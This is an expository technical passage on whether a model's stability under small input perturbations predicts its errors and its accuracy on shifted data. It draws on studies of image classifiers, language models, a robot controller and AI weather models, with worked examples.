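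As with images, combining predictions across paraphrases may be more useful than counting disagreements between them. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, train a small additional model on a language model's internal states and combine its predictions across paraphrases. For each multiple-choice question, their method returns a set of options that should contain the correct answer at a chosen rate. On seven sets of questions, the actual rate was generally close to the target. Unlike the no-flip certificate, this guarantee concerns correctness, so the calibration questions need known answers. The method also requires access to the language model's internals, and if only the new questions are reworded, the guarantee holds only under a further assumption about how the paraphrases are distributed.

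### A robot that decides when to look again

Some systems return no class probabilities. A robot controller, for example, may take a camera image and an instruction and return a list of movements. The robot carries out the first few, then the controller makes a new plan from a new image. Replanning frequently is slow, but following an old plan for too long leads to mistakes.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution*, use local sensitivity to decide how much of a plan to follow. Their controllers turn random starting numbers into a plan, so the researchers perturb those numbers and leave the camera image alone:

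1. Draw three sets of starting numbers and make a slightly changed copy of each.
2. Generate all six plans in one batch, and measure how far each movement in an original plan differs from the same movement in its copy.
3. Average this difference over the first few movements of each original plan, and discard the plans whose average is above the median.
4. In each remaining plan, stop before the first later movement whose difference exceeds the plan's own average. Follow the plan that allows the most movements.

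Suppose the differences in one plan are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The average for the first two movements is 0.2. The fifth movement is the first after those two to exceed it, so the robot can carry out four movements before it looks again.

In six simulated tasks, a robot that planned again after every movement succeeded 68.5% of the time and needed about 47 plans per successful attempt. With the sensitivity rule, it succeeded 68.7% of the time and needed about 19. A robot that always made four movements before planning again also needed about 19, but it succeeded 60.8% of the time. The rule therefore led to better timing or better plans than a fixed schedule that needed about as many plans per success.

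On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 90.7% to 93.5%, and the number of plans fell by 32%. The percentages are consistent with 36 attempts at each of three tasks, so the improvement may be three more successes in 108 attempts. The drop in the number of plans is much better established than the gain in success rate.

The extra runs added little time because the hardware could generate several plans at once. In the simulated test, generating six plans took only 16% longer than generating one on the smaller of two onboard computers. The method helps the robot choose a plan and decide when fresh information is most useful, but it does not show that the plan is correct, since a robot could consistently reach for the wrong object.

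### When the extra runs are worth their cost

For a classifier that provides its logits, the confidence or margin from one run is the sensible starting point. If there is enough compute for a few more runs, averaging the probabilities over altered copies of the input is probably better than counting how often the prediction flips. Counting flips makes sense if the user expects a particular kind of damage, such as camera noise, and has labelled examples of it. For a language model without usable probabilities, stated confidence takes the least compute to try, followed by agreement between repeated samples. Paraphrases are worth writing and checking only if they predict correctness better than repeated samples do.

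Published comparisons disagree too much to settle the choice for a new task, so the user should test it on labelled cases from the setting where the model will work. The test is to rank the cases once by the cheap signal and once with the extra runs included, and then count the errors among as many cases as the reviewers have time to check. The extra runs are worth buying if

additional errors found × cost of a missed error > number of cases × extra runs per case × cost per run.

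Suppose a company asks a language model 10,000 questions a month and can recheck 500 answers. Ten extra runs per question at $0.002 each cost $200 a month. If using those runs to choose the 500 answers means they include 165 errors instead of 150, the runs save money when a missed error costs more than about $13.

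## Using stability to predict a model's accuracy on new data

Suppose a hospital is choosing among four models that read chest scans. It has thousands of scans from its own machines but no confirmed diagnoses for them. It can run all four models on slightly altered copies of the scans. If the model with the most stable answers is usually the most accurate too, the hospital can choose without paying specialists to label the scans.

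Confidence is better than stability at finding single errors, but stability may still help predict a model's overall accuracy on new data. Although one flip is weak evidence about one scan, averaging over thousands of scans removes most of the chance variation and reveals even small differences in stability between models. Only experiments can show whether the more stable models are also more accurate.

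### Why stable models might be more accurate

A flexible model can learn chance features of its training sample along with the general pattern. Its output then rises and falls sharply between the training cases, so a small change to the input changes the output a lot. Retraining the model on another sample would put the rises and falls in different places. A model that is sensitive to small input changes may therefore also make predictions that depend heavily on which cases it was trained on.

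Statisticians divide a model's expected squared error into three parts:

error = bias + variance + noise

Bias is the squared gap between the truth and the average prediction of many retrained versions of the model. Variance is the spread of those versions' predictions around their average, and noise is randomness in the correct answers. Suppose the true value is 10 and three retrained versions of a flexible model predict 8, 10 and 12. Their average is 10, so the bias is 0, and the variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.7. A rigid model that predicts 6 every time is perfectly stable, but its bias is 16, so its average squared error is six times that of the flexible model.

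Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, connect sensitivity to the variance part. They add random noise to an image, average the resulting change over a network's K logits, and call the variance of this average S. If the weights behave like random numbers, the network amplifies the noise by the same factor as the image itself. The response to the noise then indicates how widely retrained networks would disagree:

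variance ≈ (K − 1)/K × S × (variance of the inputs / variance of the added noise)

When bias and noise are close to zero, the estimated log loss on new images is the square root of half this variance. With ten classes, an S of 0.002 and input noise with a hundredth of the inputs' variance, the variance is 0.9 × 0.002 × 100 = 0.18, and the estimated loss is √0.09 = 0.30.

Forouzesh and colleagues call their approximation crude. It requires correct labels, a network that has learned its training data almost perfectly, and new data from the same source as the training data. So it gives no reason to expect the link between stability and accuracy to hold under a distribution shift.

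Novak and colleagues traced closed paths through the space of possible images and measured a digit classifier's sensitivity to input changes along them. On a path through three training images, sensitivity dropped sharply near each image. On random paths, which pass nowhere near real digits, it stayed uniform. Data unlike the training data may therefore reduce both a network's stability and its accuracy.

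### The Jacobian norm

The sensitivity measure in that experiment was the Jacobian norm. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each class probability pᵢ changes with each input xⱼ, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares:

‖J‖ = √(Σ (∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ)²)

If we add small random noise with variance ε to every input, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖². The lender's formula has one output, so its Jacobian norm is the length of the gradient, which is 1.93 for applicant B. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each input typically moves B's score by about 0.019. Averaging the norm over many test images gives a single figure for a classifier's sensitivity to small input changes.

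Novak and colleagues compared thousands of networks that differed in size, in the formula inside their neurons and in how they were trained. For each network, the generalization gap is the drop in accuracy from training to test images. 2,160 of the networks classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, so their gaps differed only because their test accuracy did. Networks with a lower average Jacobian norm tended to have smaller gaps on all four image collections in the study.

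Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one choice, which gives stronger evidence than the overall correlation. Training on random labels instead of correct ones raised the norm and widened the gap. Adding shifted copies of the images to the training data lowered both. But every network was simple and fully connected, and the test images came from the same source as the training images. They also warn against extending the result to tasks such as weather forecasting, where the right answer may itself be sensitive to small changes.

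Forouzesh and colleagues extended the comparison to convolutional networks. Across many designs trained on part of CIFAR-10, the logarithms of S and of the test loss had a correlation of 0.97. Among networks from four widely used designs with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation was 0.65, and for the Jacobian norm it was only 0.12. They attribute the Jacobian norm's weak correlation to the softmax, which makes confident mistakes look stable. That explanation is hard to reconcile with Novak and colleagues' finding that sensitivity predicted performance less well when measured on the logits, before the softmax. The best measure seems to depend on the kind of network.

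Measuring the logits has its own drawback, because S depends on their scale. Halving all of a network's logits cuts S to a quarter of its value without changing any prediction. Counting predicted classes avoids this problem.

### Neighborhood invariance

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, proposed such a count, which later work calls neighborhood invariance. They alter each new case several times and find the share of copies that the model puts in each class:

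pⱼ(x) = copies classified as j / all copies

The score for the case is the largest of these shares:

μ(x) = max pⱼ(x)

If a model labels eight of ten altered copies of a photograph "cat" and two "dog", the score is 0.8. The model's neighborhood invariance is the average score over all the new cases.

Neighborhood invariance differs slightly from the stability measure used for single predictions, which compares each copy with the original. If the model labels the original "dog" and nine of its ten copies "cat", stability is 0.1 but neighborhood invariance is 0.9.

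Turning this score into a predicted accuracy takes four steps:

1. Collect unlabelled cases from the new setting, and make several altered copies of each.
2. Run the model on the copies and compute its average stability.
3. Do the same for several reference models whose accuracy in the new setting is known, and fit a straight line, accuracy = a × stability + b.
4. Put the new model's stability into the formula.

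Suppose three reference models have stabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, and accuracies of 0.62, 0.70 and 0.78. Accuracy rises by 0.08 for every 0.05 of stability, so the slope is a = 1.6 and the intercept is b = 0.70 − 1.6 × 0.85 = −0.66. A new model with a stability of 0.87 has a predicted accuracy of 1.6 × 0.87 − 0.66 = 0.732.

The third step needs labels for the new data. Ng and colleagues fitted each line to models trained on other data sets, using those models' accuracy on the new data. Someone who has the labels can usually measure the new model's accuracy directly. The procedure is useful in practice if the other models' accuracies are available but the labels are not. For example, another hospital might publish its results but keep its patients' diagnoses private.

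Without reference accuracies from the new setting, the score can only rank models. A line fitted on older data might have the right slope and still be ten points too high. The new model would then be right 63.2% of the time instead of the predicted 73.2%, although the models would still be ranked correctly.

### Results on images and text

Ng and colleagues tested 3,222 models on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The image models classified small photographs or digits. The text models predicted either the star rating of a product review or whether one sentence follows from another. Some models were small convolutional networks trained from scratch, and others were based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model already trained on a large body of text.

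The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy that each method's predictions account for. For text, the stability column shows the result for the best of the three main ways of altering sentences. The comparison method is Garg and colleagues' average thresholded confidence, and its column shows the result for the better of two versions.

| New data | Models | Stability | Thresholded confidence |
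|---|---|---|---|
| Small images | Various | 0.892 | 0.629 |
| Product reviews, new category | Small | 0.662 | 0.530 |
| Product reviews, new category | RoBERTa | 0.972 | 0.863 |
| Sentence pairs, new genre | Small | 0.577 | 0.382 |
| Sentence pairs, new genre | RoBERTa | 0.944 | 0.718 |
| Drug reviews | Small | 0.584 | 0.295 |
| Drug reviews | RoBERTa | 0.941 | 0.437 |
| Clinical notes | Small | 0.213 | 0.077 |
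| Clinical notes | RoBERTa | 0.739 | 0.734 |

Stability predicted accuracy better than confidence did in every row, and by a wide margin in most. The exception was the clinical notes, where the three ways of altering sentences gave R² values of only 0.08 to 0.21 for the small models, which had never seen such specialized language. For RoBERTa, stability had almost no advantage over confidence on these notes.

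The results depended heavily on the method for making altered copies. The image result of 0.892 came from random combinations of standard photo edits, while erasing patches gave 0.303 and simple flips and crops gave 0.361. On the clinical notes, replacing words at random gave 0.030 for RoBERTa, compared with 0.69 or more for the methods that produce more natural sentences. Without labels from the new setting, an analyst can't check which kind of alteration works there.

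In a test on toy reviews, using one altered copy of each review ranked the models nearly as well as using 100, while adding more reviews improved the ranking more clearly. An analyst with limited computing time is therefore better off making a few altered copies of many cases than many copies of a few cases.

Among models trained on the same data, the image score had a Kendall correlation of 0.75 with accuracy. This statistic is the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so the more stable model was also more accurate in about 87% of pairs. Among models trained on different data, the correlation was 0.65, which corresponds to about 82% of pairs.

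For images, the accuracies predicted from stability were wrong by an average of 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for thresholded confidence. Stability had an advantage in this comparison because its line was fitted using labels from the new data, while the confidence method used none. For a model that is right 73% of the time, measuring accuracy on a random sample of about 80 labelled images would give the same average error.

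Some of the text results may also overstate how well the method works. R² tends to be higher when the models differ widely in accuracy, and Ng and colleagues say that in most of their experiments they had to use deliberately wrong training labels to get a wide enough range. Some of their RoBERTa models were trained this way. A buyer choosing between four carefully trained products faces much smaller differences in accuracy.

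### Effective invariance

Neighborhood invariance treats a barely held answer the same as a firmly held one. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, add confidence. If the model gives an image and its altered copy the same class, with confidences p and q, the image's effective invariance is

EI = √(p × q),

and if the classes differ, it is 0. Confidences of 0.90 and 0.70 in the same class give √0.63 = 0.79. Confidences of 0.40 and 0.35 in the same class give only 0.37.

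Deng and colleagues computed the average score for 150 ImageNet models, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They used eight test sets, including sketches, paintings, blurred photographs and images chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them. They altered each image either by rotating it 90, 180 or 270 degrees or by removing its colour.

On all but the two hardest test sets, the linear correlation between the score and accuracy was above 0.91 for rotation and above 0.84 for colour, with accuracy on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On the two hardest, where 83 of the models were right less than 20% of the time, the linear correlations were still above 0.88, but the rank correlations fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. Most of the ordinary models were bunched at the lower end of the line, and models trained on far more data formed the upper end. Much of the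 correlation on those images may therefore reflect the amount of training data.

Much of the score's success came from including confidence. Agreement on the class alone correlated less well with accuracy on shifted images, and average confidence alone did not correlate strongly either. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the change worked on ordinary test images, but on three shifted sets its correlations with accuracy were between −0.30 and 0.13, where a good result would be close to −1. On a hard image, a network may spread its probability over many classes both before and after rotation, so the two sets of probabilities are similar even though the network has hardly recognized anything.

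Deng and colleagues also tested each of six networks on many sets of photographs with different kinds and strengths of artificial damage. For each network, they found a correlation above 0.90 between accuracy and effective invariance. A user could fit a line relating the two measures on damaged copies of labelled images from the old setting, then use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled images from a new one. This assumes that a real shift affects accuracy and stability in the same proportions as artificial damage.

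A designer can also raise a model's stability score without making the model more accurate. Deng and colleagues warn that rotation scores may not follow the usual relation with accuracy for networks built to give the same output however an image is turned. Among 14 networks of one design trained with heavily altered images, the relation held on two test sets but not on the images chosen to fool a network. An analyst should therefore find out which alterations a model was trained on before using the same ones to test it.

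### A test on 29 data sets

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of such methods. It covers 1,444 trained models, 29 shifted data sets and 10 ways of predicting performance without labels from the new data. Each method's result is the rank correlation between its scores for the models and their true accuracies. Yu and colleagues mixed networks of different designs, whereas some earlier studies compared only networks of the same design and mostly found correlations above 0.95.

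They prefer rank correlation to R² because a high R² doesn't show whether accuracy rises or falls with the score. In one of their examples, a method had an R² of 0.881 but a rank correlation of −0.911. The points lay close to a line, but it sloped the wrong way, so models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

Neighborhood invariance was run on the 27 image collections but not on the two text collections, because there was no straightforward way of altering the text. The table compares it with four other methods on the same 27:

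- Thresholded confidence finds the cut-off that gives the right accuracy on labelled data from the old setting. If a model is 90% accurate there and 90% of its confidences exceed 0.55, the cut-off is 0.55. If only 76% exceed it on the new data, the predicted accuracy is 76%.
- The difference of confidences is the change in average confidence from the old data to the new.
- Agreement uses how often different models give the same answer.
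- COTT combines confidence with a comparison between the mix of classes predicted on the new data and the mix of correct classes in the old data.

| Method | Mean rank correlation | Data sets above 0.7 | Data sets below 0 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 0.67 | 17 | 1 | −0.095 |
| Agreement | 0.65 | 18 | 2 | −0.637 |
| COTT | 0.59 | 18 | 4 | −0.883 |
| Neighborhood invariance | 0.51 | 15 | 4 | −0.786 |
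| Difference of confidences | 0.29 | 5 | 5 | −0.752 |

Neighborhood invariance is one of the better methods, but on average it ranked models less well than thresholded confidence, which needs only one run per image. It was strongest on photographs of everyday things. Its correlation was 0.929 on NICO++, where objects appear against unfamiliar backgrounds, and 0.875 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles. On ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen to fool a network, it reached 0.818, while none of the other nine methods exceeded 0.53. It also beat thresholded confidence on all three CIFAR-10 variants that Ng and colleagues had used as new data, so their favourable result still holds for that kind of image.

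Stability predicted accuracy much less well on specialized images. The correlation was 0.299 for satellite photographs and 0.540 and 0.355 for two collections from wildlife cameras. It was negative for all three medical and biological collections: −0.513 for tissue samples from a new hospital (Camelyon17), −0.538 for microscope images of cells (RxRx1) and −0.786 for chest X-rays (CheXpert). The hospital with four suppliers would probably have picked one of the worse models by choosing the most stable. One reason for such reversals is that a model can rely consistently on a misleading cue.

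The chest X-ray figure is less precise than it looks. It comes from 30 models, five runs for each of six combinations of network design and earlier training. Models from the same combination probably behave alike, so the effective sample is much smaller than 30. The models were also tested on only one group, ill women, on whom they were expected to do badly. But the result rules out treating stability as a safe guide to accuracy on medical images.

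On the same X-rays, thresholded confidence had a correlation of only 0.052 and agreement had one of −0.530, so a hospital could not have fixed the problem by switching to either. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* points out that agreement-based scores can rise when predictions are consistently wrong. It proposes combining the tested model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, after putting both on a common probability scale. This generally did better than existing methods, though the general-purpose model also has to work to some extent on the new data.

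The size of the shift explains only some of the failures. Neighborhood invariance ranked models less well on artificially damaged photographs as the damage became more severe. But most of the better methods did well on NICO++ and ObjectNet, which also differ strongly from the training data. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift in NICO++ is mainly a covariate shift in the backgrounds.

### Does stability only follow ordinary accuracy?

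When stability has predicted accuracy on new data, the reason may simply be that better models are both more stable and more accurate everywhere. If so, a buyer learns little from a stability test beyond each model's accuracy on ordinary test data, which suppliers normally report already.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a model's accuracy on data from the original source often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. When they plotted one against the other, the points lay close to a line on many datasets, including satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The pattern held across network designs, training set sizes and training times, but it was weaker for some kinds of artificial damage to images and for the tissue samples in Camelyon17.

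A partial correlation can separate the two explanations. It measures how far two quantities still move together once a third has been accounted for:

r(stability, new accuracy | old accuracy) = (r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between stability and accuracy on the new data, r₂ is the correlation between stability and accuracy on the old data, and r₃ is the correlation between the two accuracies. Suppose r₁ is 0.85, r₂ is 0.90 and r₃ is 0.95. The partial correlation is (0.85 − 0.855)/0.136, or about −0.04. In this case stability adds almost nothing to what the old accuracy already predicts, even though its correlation with the new accuracy is 0.85.

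Kalita and Singh ran this kind of check on 13 networks trained to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy on undamaged images predicted accuracy on damaged ones with a rank correlation of 0.99. Their consistency score had a partial correlation of 0.08 with accuracy on damaged images, controlling for accuracy on undamaged ones.

They also checked whether the score predicted effective robustness, meaning how far a model's accuracy on damaged images lies above or below the line that ordinary accuracy predicts. The correlation was 0.79 at first, but this depended on one poorly trained network whose confidence differed greatly from its accuracy. When they removed that network and refitted the line on a different scale, the correlation fell to 0.19, which could easily arise by chance with 12 models.

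Thirteen networks are a small sample, and a correlation of 0.99 leaves almost nothing for any other measure to explain. Kalita and Singh also measured consistency on the undamaged images, whereas Ng and colleagues and Deng and colleagues measured stability on the new data. The result is therefore strong evidence against using stability on the original data to predict accuracy on new data, but weaker evidence against using stability measured on the new data.

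Kalita and Singh's other comparisons are relevant to testing with the shifted images. When they used thresholded confidence to estimate accuracy on damaged images without labels, the average error was 4.9 percentage points. It rose to 12.4 points when they replaced confidence with the consistency score. They also built an alarm to detect when images had become damaged, and tested it on kinds of damage not used to set its threshold. Its balanced accuracy was 94% with confidence, 76% with stability and 72% with the consistency score, compared with 50% for guessing.

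A model's accuracy on the old data is a single number, so it can't explain why the model's accuracy and effective invariance fell together across Deng and colleagues' damaged photographs. Severe damage makes a model less accurate and less stable, and a stability test can detect this without labels. But damage usually lowers confidence too, and confidence gave the better estimate of accuracy in Kalita and Singh's comparison.

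A buyer could use the two kinds of evidence together. For satellite and wildlife images, Miller and colleagues found a strong linear relationship between accuracy on ordinary test data and accuracy on new data, while neighborhood invariance did poorly in ODP-Bench. The studies used different models, but the ordinary test score looks like the better basis for choosing a model for such data. For the tissue samples, the linear relationship was weaker, and higher stability and agreement tended to go with lower accuracy on new data, so a buyer would need labelled samples.

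### Evidence from language models

For language models the evidence is less direct. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 of them on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Paraphrasing the questions changed overall accuracy only modestly, but on some tests the answers to more than 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong. These results don't show whether the rate of switching on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another. That would have to be tested the way Ng and colleagues tested their measure.

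The same rival explanation arises in research on how language models perform outside their training data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines whether a model that does well on one unfamiliar test set also does well on others. Models that are better on familiar data tend to do better on all the unfamiliar test sets, so the study reports partial correlations that control for performance on familiar data.

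*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) tested whether several measures of the geometry of a model's internal numbers could predict its loss on computer code, which served as the unfamiliar data. One measure, which is roughly the number of independent directions those numbers use, had a rank correlation of 0.831 with the loss, but the partial correlation was 0.117. Including the measure did not improve predictions, and loss on familiar text was the better predictor. A stability score for language models would have to pass the same check, although none of the measures tested here is a perturbation test.

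*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) estimates a language model's accuracy on new tasks from its uncertainty. It records how spread out the model's word probabilities are as the model writes each answer. A second, much smaller model learns from a few labelled benchmarks how these measurements relate to correct answers, then gives every answer in an unlabelled benchmark a probability of being right. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy. One version uses labelled examples from school arithmetic and olympiad mathematics to cover both easy and very hard problems. The method uses signals from the answer the model is already writing, while a paraphrase test needs several more answers to every question. That extra computation would be justified only if paraphrase stability improved the estimate on benchmarks that neither method has seen.

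## When stable decisions are wrong and sensitive ones are right

A classifier that always predicts the most common class in its training data has a stability of 1, because no perturbation can change its prediction. If that class makes up 90% of the training cases, the classifier is right 90% of the time on similar data. In a new setting with two equally common classes, it is right only 50% of the time, although its stability is still 1.

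For any model, stability depends only on the model and its inputs, so it can be the same in two settings with different true answers, as it was for the infection model at the second clinic. Reversing every true answer in a two-class task would turn 90% accuracy into 10% without changing any stability score.

Flips are more informative because they prove that errors exist. If two copies of a case have the same correct answer and the model answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. If the model's most common answer covers 80% of a case's copies, at most 80% of its answers can be right. Averaged over all cases, this means that

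accuracy on the altered copies ≤ neighborhood invariance.

The ceiling can be far above the actual accuracy. The language model that answered four questions in five wordings each was right 55% of the time. If its wrong answers to each question were all the same, its neighborhood invariance was (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.85.

### Shortcuts that small changes leave in place

Shortcuts, features that correlate with the correct answer in the training data but not in use, are a common cause of stable errors. ODP-Bench, by Yu and colleagues, includes a set of portraits in which most training photographs show blond women or dark-haired men, while most test photographs show blond men. A network trained to recognize blond hair can do well on the training data by recognizing women instead.

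Suppose 95% of the women in the training photographs are blond and 95% of the men are dark-haired. A network that predicts hair color from sex alone is right on 95% of these photographs, but it is always wrong about blond men. Slightly blurring, rotating or brightening a photograph of a blond man leaves him recognizable as a man, so the network repeats its error on nearly every altered copy.

Multiple-choice questions contain a different kind of cue, the answer options. A model can compare them and pick the most plausible one, even if it could not have produced the answer without them. Adding typos or paraphrasing the question does not reveal this reliance on the options, because they stay in place. *From Small to Large* (2026) removed the options from 2,576 medical questions and asked twelve language models to answer freely. Accuracy fell by an average of 31.3 percentage points, and the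 drop was statistically significant for every model.

Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing among four options. But guessing can add at most 25 points, and the drop was larger, so the models must also have used the options to rule out wrong answers or recognize the right one. That is a legitimate skill in an exam, but doctors usually don't give a model a list of possible answers. Models with extra training on medical data appeared to depend on the options more than general models did. The options also made small models look closer to large ones than they were.

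### Stable errors on retinal scans

A change in how common the classes are can also produce stable errors. Kalita and Singh analysed a case in OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans in four classes. Four networks with only their last layer trained on the scans classified 62% to 65% of the test images correctly, but their average consistency scores were between 0.93 and 0.945. For ResNet-18, one of the four, accuracy was 0.629 and consistency was 0.930, a difference of 0.301. On natural photographs, the same kinds of network had accuracy only 0.01 to 0.07 below consistency.

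The rotation that left every scan unchanged is responsible for little of this. Without it, ResNet-18's consistency would fall only to about 0.92.

Most of the networks' layers had learned from general photographs, so Kalita and Singh first checked whether this made them poorly suited to medical images. Training the last layer for longer did not help. Retraining all the layers of ResNet-18 raised accuracy to 0.742 and shrank the gap to −0.156. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans reached an accuracy of 0.753, with a gap of −0.206. At an earlier stage of its training, when its accuracy was nearly equal to the original network's, its gap was slightly larger than the original's (−0.331 against −0.308). The gap stayed below −0.10 in all 33 runs, so unsuitable training images cannot be the whole explanation.

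The class frequencies explain more of the errors. In the training data, 47.2% of the scans were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, while the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. ResNet-18 recognized only 12% of the drusen scans. Its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its others, so a stability check would not have flagged them.

If only the class frequencies have changed, a standard correction can adjust for them. It adds to each class's logit the quantity

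log(share of the class in the new data / share in the training data).

The correction is log(0.25/0.080) = 1.14 for drusen and log(0.25/0.472) = −0.64 for normal scans. Suppose the network gives a scan a logit of 2.0 for "normal" and 0.6 for "drusen". After the correction the logits are 1.36 and 1.74, and the prediction changes to drusen. The image is the same, but the prediction no longer relies on normal scans being six times as common as drusen.

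Across the 33 runs, this correction reduced the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen scans recognized from 14% to 53%. The correction used the true frequencies in the test set, which a hospital would rarely know. When Kalita and Singh estimated the frequencies from unlabelled scans instead, the gap shrank only to −0.224.

The rest of the gap remains unexplained. On a separate set of scans with the same class frequencies as the training data, the networks with only the last layer trained still had gaps of about −0.10 to −0.13, while two networks with all layers retrained had almost none.

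To see whether class frequencies can cause stable errors, Kalita and Singh trained a network on CIFAR-10 after removing most of the bird and cat photographs, then tested it on equal numbers of all ten classes.

| Bird and cat images kept for training | Overall accuracy | Birds and cats recognized | Stability on birds and cats | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.3% | 77% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
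| 10% | 82.1% | 48% | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 2% | 74.9% | 9% | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Accuracy fell by 11 points while overall consistency stayed the same. Correcting for class frequencies removed about four-fifths of the extra gap. This experiment provides stronger evidence than the retinal analysis because the researchers changed only the number of training images in two classes. An analyst who suspects this problem should check the share of each class that the model recognizes, which requires some labelled examples of the rare classes.

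The gap equals the model's instability minus its error rate, which for ResNet-18 on the retinal scans is 0.070 − 0.371 = −0.301. A gap near zero does not show that a model is reliable, because the gap is also near zero when both rates are high and about equal.

### A barely trained classifier

Kalita and Singh also trained the last layer of another network for only 50 steps. This network was wrong on 20.7% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.9% for the fully trained version. Yet its consistency score was only slightly lower, at 0.945 compared with 0.955.

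The barely trained classifier spread its probability almost evenly over the ten classes, with an average confidence of only 0.255. Altering an image hardly changed these low confidences, and half of the consistency score rewards stable confidence. Its predicted classes were also fairly stable, at 0.909 compared with 0.943. None of the other versions of the score that Kalita and Singh tried exposed the problem, but comparing confidence with accuracy did, because a classifier that is right 79% of the time should not report an average confidence of about 25%.

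### When the right answer changes quickly

Sensitivity can also be correct. Suppose a program checks whether people will be old enough to vote on election day. Someone who turns 18 the day after the election cannot vote, but someone born one day earlier can. A program that gives the same answer for both birth dates is more stable, but it is wrong about one of them. Decisions near a true boundary like this should change when a small change to the input crosses it.

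A photograph of a cat normally still shows a cat after any small change to its pixels. Novak and colleagues suggest that this stability in natural images is why less sensitive networks did better in their experiments. They warned that weather forecasting is an exception. Tiny differences between two starting states of the atmosphere can grow until the weather is completely different, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect.

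Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI weather models reproduce the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) started groups of forecasts from almost identical conditions and measured how fast their winds diverged. In two physics-based models, the smallest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. They did not grow this rapidly in the AI models. When the initial differences were large, both kinds of model behaved similarly. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors in these models spread correctly from small to large scales, but the fast early growth of very small errors was reproduced poorly.

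The AI models forecast accurately even though they are less sensitive to tiny changes in their starting conditions than the atmosphere is. One likely reason is that measurements of the atmosphere contain errors much larger than the changes in these tests, so ordinary forecasts seldom depend on how a model responds to such small changes. The excess stability could still mislead a forecaster who estimates uncertainty by running a model from several slightly different starting points, because forecasts that stay too close together make the weather look more predictable than it is.

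### Testing changes that should alter the answer

The remedy is to add label-changing perturbations to the test. These need someone who knows the correct answer after the change, and that brings in the information about the true answers that a stability score lacks. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | The model's answer stays | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct answer stays** | Stable, but possibly wrong both times | Too sensitive, and wrong at least once |
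| **The correct answer changes** | Too stable, and wrong at least once | Responsive, but the new answer may still be wrong |

The classifier that always predicts one class passes every test in the top row and fails every test in the bottom row. A network that uses sex as a shortcut for hair colour fails in both rows. If an editor darkens a blond woman's hair, the network still predicts "blond". If the editor replaces her face with a man's and leaves her hair unchanged, the prediction wrongly changes. The second edit is much larger than a slight blur, so it changes a cue that ordinary stability tests leave alone.

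Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) formalize the same distinction in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They write o(x) for the correct answer to input x, as a human would judge it. A change Δ to the input is a nuisance if the correct answer stays the same, o(x + Δ) = o(x), and semantic if it changes, o(x + Δ) ≠ o(x).

In 2020 researchers began using both kinds of change to test language software. CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, applies the methods of software testing to language models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* describes its invariance tests, in which the wording changes but the prediction should not. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed that experts write several close variants of a test case and label each with its correct answer. These variants,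 called a contrast set, can include changes that reverse the answer. Under a measure called contrast consistency, a model gets credit for the set only if it answers every member correctly.

Contrast consistency, like worst-case accuracy, tends to fall as the number of variants grows. A low score is therefore not by itself evidence that a model ignores the changes, and an analyst should also report accuracy on each variant.

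### Networks that ignore what matters

Jacobsen and colleagues showed how much a network can ignore. They built an image classifier that can run backwards, so that its full set of output numbers determines the image exactly. Only some of those numbers are logits, and the classifier does not use the rest for its decision. The researchers made new images in three steps:

1. Run two different photographs through the network.
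2. Combine the logits from one photograph with the unused numbers from the other.
3. Run the network backwards to get an image with this combination.

The resulting image looked like the photograph that supplied the unused numbers, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 logits as the other photograph. The predicted class, confidence and margin were therefore identical, so none of them could have revealed the error. The network misclassified 29.5% of ordinary test photographs, which is within the range of about 25% to 30% for the standard networks in the comparison. A search-based version of the attack also worked on a standard network that cannot be run backwards.

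They trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the training labels but not for using every feature that bears on the answer. If fur texture is enough to identify the dogs in the training data, the network can ignore their shape.

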